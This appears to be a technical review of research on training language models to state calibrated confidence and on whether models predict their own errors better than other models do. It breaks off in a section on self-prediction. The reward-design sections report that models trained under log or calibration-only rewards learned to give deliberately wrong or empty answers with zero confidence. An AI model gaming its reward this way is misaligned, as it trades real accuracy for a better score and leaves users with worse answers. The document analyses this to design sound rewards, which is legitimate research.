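OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was probably the first model to learn to state how sure it was. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained it on arithmetic problems, which they sorted into subtypes by operation and number of digits. They sampled 100 questions from each subtype and used the share that GPT-3 answered correctly as the label for every question of that subtype. If GPT-3 got 30% of two-digit multiplications right, even an easy one such as 10 × 10 would be labeled 30%. The labels therefore formed the kind of lookup table that the artifact reading describes.

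"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" reports training GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction problems, then testing it on multiplication and division and on problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table gives Brier scores. The constant baseline assigns every problem the same confidence, the one that scored best on the training problems.

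| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Trained probability that the answer is "true" | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |

On the problems with several right answers, accuracy was about 31 points higher than in training. The model's stated confidence was off by 16 points on average, so it must have risen by at least roughly half the required amount, whereas a memorized average would not have risen. But on multiplication and division, the trained model did no better than the constant baseline. Lin and colleagues describe it as overfitted to the training problems, and it seemed to state only numbers that had appeared as labels.

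In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) trained models with finer labels, grading individual answers as right or wrong, so that a model could learn to judge each answer as well as the type of question. A model trained this way can learn to use any cue that predicts success, whether it comes from the question, the wording of the answer or the model's own state. That makes its stated confidence more useful but makes it harder to tell what the model has learned.

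### A reward for accuracy and calibration

Labels prepared in advance go out of date as a model improves. Reinforcement learning avoids this by grading each attempt as the model makes it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it and states a confidence q. Its reward is

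R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets one point for being right and loses the squared error of its confidence either way.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row suggests a way to cheat. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and be perfectly calibrated. The theorem of Damani and colleagues shows that this doesn't pay. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as before, so the expected reward is

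p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, and that reward is p². Since p² increases with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, one with a 20% chance has 0.04, and a deliberate mistake has 0. Claiming certainty about the 70% answer would lower its expected reward to 0.40.

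Both halves of the reward are necessary. Without the point for correctness, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for the 70% answer and 0 for a deliberate mistake. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on calibration alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score also breaks the guarantee, even though both are proper. With a stated confidence of q, the reward becomes 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model says so, its expected reward is 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19, which is less than the 0 it would get for giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

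At low confidence, a correct answer loses more calibration points than a wrong one. The bonus for correctness has to cover this difference at every confidence level, or the model will sometimes score higher by choosing a worse answer. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, where p is the model's stated confidence. This never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 at 10% confidence and 4.6 at 1%. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus can cover it at every confidence level.

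Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic reward, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. But the logarithmic reward did not cause this failure on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

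Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the problem does occur on ordinary datasets. Under the logarithmic reward, a model scores higher on average by answering wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Doubling the Brier penalty has the same effect below 50%. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs missing. Questions are harder when the missing paragraphs are relevant.

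| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. To give up selectively like this, it needed some estimate of its chances. But that estimate need not involve self-knowledge, since any reader can notice that a relevant paragraph is missing.

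In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interpret the RLCR reward as the average payoff to a user who sees an answer only if the model's confidence q reaches a threshold t. The user gains 1 from a right answer, loses 1 from a wrong one and gets 2t − 1 if the system withholds the answer. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the payoff is exactly y − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wu and colleagues also tried the more direct approach of putting the threshold in the prompt and rewarding the model for abstaining below it. The model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, although a model with a usable estimate of its chance of being right would only have had to compare that estimate with the threshold.

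### Results away from the training task

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs and on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and math.

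For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on correctness alone. They also trained two separate classifiers, each a full 7-billion-parameter model, to read that copy's answers and predict which were right. One classifier was trained to minimize cross-entropy and the other to minimize the Brier score.

| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | AUROC | Brier | Other datasets: ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
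| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| With cross-entropy classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| With Brier classifier | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training with RLCR barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, compared with 63.0% when training for correctness alone). On the other datasets, the model's calibration error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was almost unchanged. Its stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, but was a much poorer estimate of how often it was right.

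The RLCR model's stated confidence varied much less between datasets than its accuracy did. It answered 12% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA and 91% on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.34 and 0.30. Because these accuracies are so near the ends of the scale, the errors must be mostly overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA. Its average confidence was therefore about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only about 15 points, compared with 79 points for accuracy.

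Using the model's accuracy a on a dataset as the confidence for every answer in it would give a Brier score of a(1 − a). Averaged over the six unfamiliar datasets, this baseline scores 0.17, better than the model's 0.21. The model clearly beat it only on TriviaQA. Using the overall accuracy of 56% for every answer in all six datasets would score 0.25, worse than the model. Estimating the accuracy on each dataset requires graded answers, which the model didn't have, but a few dozen would give a rough figure.

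The steady AUROC is also weaker evidence than it looks, because answers are easier to rank by confidence on some datasets than on others. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in the same way, its AUROC was 0.58 on HotpotQA and 0.71 on other datasets, and it was already higher on the other datasets before training. HotpotQA answers may be harder to rank, in which case an equal AUROC on other datasets could hide a real loss in ranking ability.

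Training on math gave worse results. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.67 on math to 0.60 on unfamiliar datasets, where its Brier score was 0.28, worse than stating 50% every time. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated RLCR with math training and found that AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.76 to 0.66 for Qwen3-8B.

Wu and colleagues are more optimistic and call calibration a "transferable meta-skill". Their main example is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on math, whose calibration error on SimpleQA was about as low as that of the much larger Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But small models answer very few SimpleQA questions correctly, so a small model that gave low confidence to every answer would also be well calibrated. Lee and Lee also tested a version of this method. On unfamiliar datasets, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.51 after training, and Qwen3-8B fell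 from 0.65 to 0.60.

The two classifiers illustrate the artifact reading. They started from the same model, learned from the same answers and did about equally well on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, where 12% of the answers were right, the cross-entropy classifier's average confidence was about 76%, while the Brier classifier's was at most 18%. But the Brier classifier's average confidence was also only about 17% on GSM8K, where 80% of the answers were right, so its low confidence on SimpleQA isn't evidence of better judgment. Both classifiers minimized proper scores, and the training data didn't determine how confident either would be on unfamiliar questions.

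RLCR generalized better than the classifiers after training on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model reasons about its uncertainty before giving a number, it uses the same internal representations to answer and to judge, and it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy changes during training. That last reason would favor tracking, but RLCR's advantage was much smaller after training on math. There, the classifiers ranked answers better on the training task (0.78 against 0.67) and only slightly worse on other tasks.

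The written analysis matters less than the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on other datasets. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis left its ECE at 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on the others. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers on answers with and without the analysis. Small classifiers did better with it, but 7-billion-parameter classifiers did about as well without it, so the analysis may mostly spell out signs of error that a capable classifier can detect in the solution.

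They also checked whether the confidences were consistent with each other. If a model gives several conflicting answers to a question, at most one can be right, so its confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 100%, though by less than the totals for the model trained only on correctness.

### Rating one question and choosing between two

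A model with a single estimate of its own reliability should be able to use that estimate in more than one way. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this with two tasks. In the rating task, the model answers a question and gives its confidence as a number. In the comparison task, it gets two questions, picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly, and then answers both.

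The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on labels based on how consistently each model answered. They sampled several answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one. For confidence ratings, they converted that share into the accuracy they had observed at that level of agreement. For example, if answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time, the label was 60%. For comparisons between questions, the correct choice was the question with higher agreement.

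Rating training worked well on new questions from the same sources. For GPT-4.1-mini, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.05 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam), from 0.75 to 0.04 on GSM8K, and from 0.41 to 0.08 on TriviaQA. AUROC also rose, from 0.53 to 0.76 on GSM8K, although accuracy hardly changed.

Without the conversion step, ECE on the three sources rose from 0.04–0.08 to 0.23–0.37, while AUROC stayed about the same. The ranking of answers by confidence came from the model's own consistency, and the match between confidence and accuracy came from a conversion table fitted to particular datasets.

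The next table shows what happened on unfamiliar subjects after training on all three sources together.

| Test set | Before: AUROC, ECE | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.76, 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.79, 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.15 |

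Rating training helped in medicine and law, but much less than on the familiar sources, and it made calibration worse on TruthfulQA. Comparison training had no reliable effect on ratings. Rating training also did not make GPT-4.1-mini better at picking the question it would answer more consistently, and on LegalBench the model did no better than chance.

If rating and comparing relied on one underlying ability, a model could estimate its confidence once for each question, state that estimate in the rating task, and pick the larger of two estimates in the comparison task. Training that made the estimates more accurate would then improve performance on both. Steyvers and colleagues conclude instead that the model learns rating and comparing as separate routines.

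Another explanation is that the model has one underlying estimate but needs separate training to report it in each format. Joint training offers some support for this. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings improved more with joint training than with rating training alone, as expected if both tasks draw on something shared. Its comparisons improved too. Llama's ratings also benefited, but its comparisons got worse than with comparison training alone (0.66 against 0.69 on unfamiliar subjects). The tasks also differ in timing, because the model compares two questions before answering either but gives a rating along with an answer.

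### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* trains a model to state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. Suppose the model tries a question ten times and succeeds in six. The target for the first confidence is 60% on all ten attempts, while the target for the second is 100% on the six successes and 0% on the four failures. If the second target were also 60% on every attempt, training would not reward the model for learning to tell its successful attempts from its failed ones.

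*CALIBER* compared this method with simplified versions of earlier ones, including RLCR, under the same conditions. All the models were trained on math, and the table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model. "Swapped" means that each of the two confidences was given the other's target.

| Test set | RLCR: ECE, AUROC | Swapped | Matched targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math (same source) | 0.092, 0.753 | 0.024, 0.790 | 0.028, 0.806 |
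| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.149, 0.601 | 0.123, 0.600 | 0.093, 0.585 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161, 0.814 | 0.128, 0.800 | 0.082, 0.809 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546, 0.655 | 0.529, 0.640 | 0.296, 0.669 |

The swapped and matched versions were about equally well calibrated on math, but on SimpleQA the matched version had little more than half the calibration error of the swapped one. Again, tests on familiar data couldn't show which kind of training would keep a model calibrated on unfamiliar questions. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, hardly differed between methods, so nearly all of the gain on unfamiliar questions came from stated confidence levels being closer to actual accuracy.

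The later confidence did respond to the attempt itself. On the unfamiliar datasets, it was 5 points higher than the earlier confidence when the answer was right and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong. These adjustments are small, so the final confidence was mostly set before the model began to reason. *CALIBER* suggests that its results on unfamiliar data may be better because the early estimate captures cues to a question's subject, format or difficulty. If so, the skill that transfers is largely one of judging questions.

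### The hold of initial habits

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined the confidence levels that three models stated before any calibration training, which they call the "confidence prior". All three relied on a few high values, even when their answers were wrong. Fewer than 5% of their answers came with a confidence below 50%.

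A number that rarely comes up also learns slowly. If the model states confidence c_i with probability π_i, the learning signal for that number is

π_i × (expected reward for c_i − average expected reward)

Suppose the true chance of being right is 40%, and the model says 95% on 98 attempts in 100 and 40% on the other two. Saying 40% has a much better expected calibration reward (−0.24) than saying 95% (−0.54). But because the model rarely says 40%, the training signal in its favor is only 0.02 × 0.296 ≈ 0.006. If the model used the two numbers equally often, the signal would be 0.076, almost 13 times as strong.

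Qwen3-8B kept its narrow range of confidence values throughout RLCR training. Between an easier and a harder math benchmark, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence by only 9.7%. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of supervised training before RLCR. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%, and the average across all the sampled answers is still 40%. They used equal numbers of examples for every target value, so the training covered the whole scale.

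| Training of Qwen3-8B | Math: ECE, AUROC | Unfamiliar subjects: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344, 0.719 | 0.469, 0.657 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.142, 0.799 | 0.255, 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145, 0.824 | 0.312, 0.694 |
| Supervised stage, then RLCR | 0.086, 0.863 | 0.182, 0.713 |

Four other reinforcement learning methods improved in the same way, so part of the poor calibration after RLCR was a leftover habit that better preparation could weaken. This partly supports the idea of a mask. On unfamiliar subjects, however, the ranking improved by only 2 points, and the supervised stage alone made it worse while nearly halving the calibration error. A model can therefore learn to give more sensible confidence numbers without getting better at judging which answers warrant them.

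The choice of reward also affects the confidence a model states. Tan and colleagues compared rewards that all favor an honest report but penalize departures from it differently. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, stating either 50% or 90% instead of 70% lowers its expected reward by 0.04 under the RLCR reward. Another of their rewards gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Under that reward, the expected loss is 0.05 for stating 50% and 0.13 for stating 90%.

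A model that knew its chances of being correct and reported them exactly would behave the same under both rewards. In practice, models trained on rewards that punish overconfidence more heavily mostly ended up less confident, except for one model on one math dataset, where many badly formatted answers distorted the results. The stated confidences therefore partly reflect how heavily the reward penalized each kind of mistake, as one would expect when training stops short of its optimum.

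### Revealed, created or learned from cues

Calibration training might teach a model to express an estimate it already had of its own reliability, to form such an estimate, or to recognize which questions tend to be hard. There is some evidence for each so far.

Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated with 50 examples in its prompt, and no change to its parameters, as it was after training on about 10,000. This suggests that training reveals something the model could already use to judge its answers. But this could have been a sense of how difficult each question was, which a model might well acquire from ordinary text.

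The HotpotQA results suggest that the RLCR model relied on cues in the prompt. When some questions lacked relevant paragraphs, as in training, the model ranked its answers by confidence with an AUROC of 0.80. When both relevant paragraphs were always present, this fell to 0.69. Much of its skill on the training task apparently came from noticing missing evidence, which affects the model's reliability but is a property of the prompt.

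The gains from training shrink on unfamiliar subjects and mostly fail to carry over between Steyvers and colleagues' two tasks, rating and comparing. This uneven transfer best fits the view that training builds something specific to the subjects and tasks it covers. If the model already had a general estimate of how likely it was to be right, and training only taught it to report that estimate, the gains should extend to every subject and both tasks. Defenders of an existing estimate can reply that the model must learn to report it separately for different subjects and formats, but they would have to say in advance which ones.

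An experiment could distinguish between these accounts by changing what the model knows after its confidence training has ended. Suppose researchers collect several hundred facts of one kind that a model doesn't know, such as the birthplaces of minor poets. They use graded answers on other subjects to train one copy of the model to state its confidence, and train another copy using only the average accuracy for each type of question, as Lin and colleagues did. Then they teach both copies a random half of the birthplaces, without mentioning confidence.

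Because the questions in the two halves look alike and are equally obscure, a model that relies on cues to difficulty would give both halves the same confidence. A model that tracks its own reliability would become more confident about the half it had learned, by about as much as its accuracy had risen. The untaught half would show whether the extra training had made the model more confident about poets in general.

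If the copy trained on averages passed, the training must have revealed an existing ability, because its labels couldn't have taught it to separate known from unknown facts of the same type. If only the copy trained on graded answers passed, the training may have created the ability. Both copies might also have had the ability already, since training on the same label for a whole type of fact discourages a model from expressing differences within that type. Asking the original model for its confidence, with a few worked examples in the prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

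The researchers should also teach the model some false birthplaces, to check that its confidence tracks its accuracy and not just how firmly it has learned an answer. Fu and colleagues found that models' judgments of what they could answer mostly didn't change when the models were taught new facts. Running the test on models trained with calibration rewards would show whether such training changes this result.

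## Whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model does

The birthplace experiment changes what a model knows and measures how its confidence responds. Another test leaves the model unchanged and compares its predictions with a second model's. If a model's confidence draws on information about itself, the model should predict its own mistakes better than an equally able model that has the same questions and the same record of right and wrong answers. If the second model does just as well, whatever the confidence is based on is also available to other models.

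### What an outsider lacks

Privileged knowledge is information in a model's own states that an outsider with the same question lacks. What counts as privileged depends on the outsider's resources, because anyone with a copy of the model could recompute those states. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines introspection as a model's learning about its own internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

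Song and colleagues argue against a looser definition by Comşa and Shanahan, under which a model introspects if it correctly describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly says they have a fever, and the fever did cause the report, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

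The dispute began with a model that seemed able to identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Song and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after being asked for a crazy sentence and "low" after being asked for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and no better than chance.

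When applied to calibration, the strict definition excludes some methods that work well. Sampling 50 answers from a model and counting how many agree can reveal a lot about its reliability, but anyone with access to the model can do that with the same amount of computation. A confidence estimate that the model gives right after reading the question could qualify, provided no outsider can match it with as little computation.

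A strong model may predict any model's errors better than a weak one does, and some models' errors are easier to predict than others'. To control for both, researchers usually take two models and have each predict its own errors and the other's. They count it as evidence of privileged knowledge if the models, on average, predict their own errors better than each other's.

### Two models with different reading

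In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues made the first attempt to test whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model does, using their trained "I know" score. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. They pretrained model A on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model's score on that model's own record of right and wrong answers to trivia questions.

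The two models mostly got the same questions right, so the interesting questions were the 650 that only A got right and the 826 that only B did.

| Average "I know" score | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was about 6 points more confident on the questions that only it could answer than on those that only the other model could answer. A shared estimate of difficulty can't produce this gap, because it would shift both models' confidence in the same direction. But the gap is small. A model that predicted its own errors perfectly would have confidence near 100% on the first group and near 0% on the second.

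Even those 6 points may have come from the training record rather than the model's own state. If A was good at geography, any model trained on A's record could have learned that. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's record. For predicting A, starting from either model gave an AUROC of 0.863. For predicting B, starting from B gave 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. They called these results "mixed but encouraging".

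### One predictor for many models

*Generalized Correctness Models* reports the same kind of test on newer models, using questions from the MMLU exam. The predictor received only the question in one version, and both the question and the answer it had to judge in the other. The table gives AUROCs for two of the paper's pairs, along with the earlier result. The last column, calculated here from the others, is the average advantage of a model predicting itself.

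| Pair and what the predictor saw | First model's errors: predicted by itself, by the other | Second model's errors: predicted by itself, by the other | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B, question only (Kadavath and colleagues) | 0.863, 0.863 | 0.872, 0.846 | +0.013 |
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, question only | 0.747, 0.753 | 0.763, 0.732 | +0.013 |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, question only | 0.728, 0.703 | 0.730, 0.737 | +0.009 |
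| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, with the answer | 0.788, 0.875 | 0.838, 0.784 | −0.017 |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the answer | 0.775, 0.804 | 0.791, 0.790 | −0.014 |

The paper reports no consistent advantage for self-prediction, which is a fair description. With about 3,500 test questions, the sampling error of a single AUROC in the newer tests is around 0.01, so each of these averages is weak evidence on its own. All three question-only averages are slightly positive, however, which is curious.

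The paper's most prominent figures are accuracies, which are less informative. Given only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's results with 78.2%. But Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have been as accurate as either model.

A predictor that is shown another model's answer can grade it if it can answer the question correctly itself. Qwen, which gets 83.5% of MMLU right, graded Llama's answers far better than Llama did. Self-prediction is also at a disadvantage here, because the same fault that led a model to a wrong answer will make it rate that answer as correct. In a further comparison of five smaller models, done without any training, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model's correctness, including its own, but it predicted its own correctness less well than that of the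 other four.

If models have no special insight into themselves, one predictor might work for all of them. The researchers trained a single Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and compared it with eight specialist predictors, each trained on one model's answers. The general predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866 on MMLU, compared with 0.825 for the specialists, and it did better on all eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (0.867 against 0.835). It also beat a specialist on Phi-3-mini, although its training data included none of that model's answers.

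On this evidence the paper concludes that confidence estimation is "a cross-model skill", which a predictor learns from records of past performance and not by introspection. Part of that skill must be knowledge of the subject. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the model that had answered lowered the AUROC by just 0.005, so the predictor relied little on that model's particular strengths. The general predictor also learned from about eight times as many graded answers as any specialist, which may explain part of its lead.

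The skill carried over less well to new questions than to new models. On TriviaQA, the general predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as a specialist trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 against the specialist's 0.023. Refitting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, lowered its ECE to 0.031. As in the earlier tests on unfamiliar data, the ranking held up but the probabilities had to be refitted.

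Probes provide similar evidence. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that when probes used a model's hidden states to detect wrong answers, the model's size appeared to matter more than whether it had written the answers.

### Frontier models without training

All these predictors needed training on graded answers. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) instead asked 20 models whether they could answer each question before the models tried it. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the questions covered general knowledge, law, math and scientific programming.

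One experiment tested seven combinations of model and benchmark. It asked the model 20 times, used its share of "yes" replies as its confidence, and compared this with the average reply of all the models. The group average predicted the individual model's success better in six cases, and the seventh was almost a tie. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's own replies predicted its success on general-knowledge questions with an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.750 for the group's replies.

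This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a group can predict better than an individual who has some private information. Averaging over many models cancels their separate errors. Similarly, a person's doctor, sister and three friends may together predict whether she will finish a marathon better than she can, even if she knows something about her knees that they don't.

In a test that is harder to explain away, Moran and Whiting took pairs of models and compared them on questions that one predicted it could answer and the other predicted it couldn't. If these predictions reflect each model's own strengths, the model that predicted success should do better on those questions. On general knowledge, the correlation was 0.037, where 0 means no relationship, and it disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy. Math only appeared to be an exception. Moran and Whiting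 read the replies and found that the reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, had often solved it.

A yes-or-no verdict is a crude measure, however. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that counted features such as the words "maybe" and "stuck" in the model's reasoning predicted success better than the model's own verdicts did. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on graded results, but the reasoning evidently contained information that the verdicts left out.

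### How agreement can hide a private signal

In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues accept that other models usually predict a model's errors as well as the model itself does, but dispute what this shows. They point out that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. When they compared Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two models' results matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems.

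Suppose two models each get half of a set of questions right, and are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. One model knows perfectly which questions it can answer itself but knows nothing about the other model. If it predicts that the other model will get the same questions right, its predictions will have an AUROC of 0.80, which is higher than many real probes score. A model can therefore predict another model's errors very well using only knowledge of its own, and a comparison on all questions would show no advantage for a model predicting itself.

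Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on internal states at the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. One probe used the model's own states, and others used the states of different models given the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own probe had no reliable advantage. They then scored the same probes, without retraining, on only the questions that one of the two models being compared had answered correctly and the other had not.

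On these questions, the model's own states predicted its success better than other models' states did in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The two math datasets showed no such advantage, and on one of them other models' states often predicted better. The advantage on facts was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this reflects each model's retrieval of facts from its own memory.

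They put the advantage at about 5% of the distance between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. In a later comparison that added a larger Qwen model, Gemma's own probe beat the best outsider on TriviaQA by 0.034, which they give as 6.8% of that distance. The distance was therefore 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50, so the outsider's AUROC was about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation for the other factual results puts the outsiders between roughly 0.46 and 0.56 and the models' own probes between 0.49 and 0.57. These are averages over layers, and the best single layers did somewhat better. Even so, a model's own states were only slightly better than chance at predicting its success on the questions where private knowledge would matter most.

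### An outsider misled by its own signal

The choice of questions may also exaggerate the advantage. Because the two models usually succeed or fail on the same questions, the outsider's probe learns to use the outsider's own success as a sign that the other model will succeed. The test includes only questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails, so this signal, which helps on other questions, is misleading on every test question.

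Suppose model A's own probe gives a high score to 55% of the questions A gets right and 45% of those it gets wrong, for an AUROC of 0.55. Suppose also that model B's states hold an equally good signal about B. The probe that reads B's states will then give a high score to 45% of the questions A gets right and 55% of those it gets wrong, for an AUROC of 0.45. The gap between the probes is 0.10, but A's private signal adds only 0.05 to the 0.50 that an outsider with no information would achieve.

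Ashuach and colleagues recognized the reverse of this problem. They avoided training on the selected questions because a probe could then have succeeded by reversing the outsider's signal. They also considered the objection that these questions are harder, and replied that greater difficulty should hurt all probes equally, whereas the outsiders lost more. This reply addresses difficulty but doesn't rule out a reversed signal, which would also make the outsiders lose more.

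This objection weakens the result but does not eliminate it. An outsider can be misled by its own signal only if it has one. If every model's states held only the same information about question difficulty, reversing the outcomes would hurt the model's own probe as much as the outsider's. A gap therefore suggests that at least one of the two models has information specific to itself. Each of the three models took both roles and the gap appeared every time, so the most natural conclusion is that models have some private information about which facts they can recall, but less than the size of the gap suggests.

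A third model would make the test fairer. On questions where A and B disagree, model C will sometimes succeed when A does and sometimes when B does, so its signal about its own success should be roughly neutral as a predictor of A's. If A's states still predicted A's success better than C's states did, B's reversed signal couldn't be the reason.

The gap may be absent in math because the probes read the model's state before it had written anything. A factual answer took at most 32 tokens, and much of the retrieval behind it may already have happened by the end of the question. A math solution could run to 2,048 tokens, and its success depends partly on mistakes the model hasn't made yet. This fits the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that models are poor at predicting their own answers when they have to work through a problem first.

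### Predicting one's own behavior

Self-prediction has succeeded most clearly when models predict what they will say, rather than whether it will be correct. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts, for example what the second character of their reply would be or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and trained other models on the same examples.

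| Model whose behavior is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

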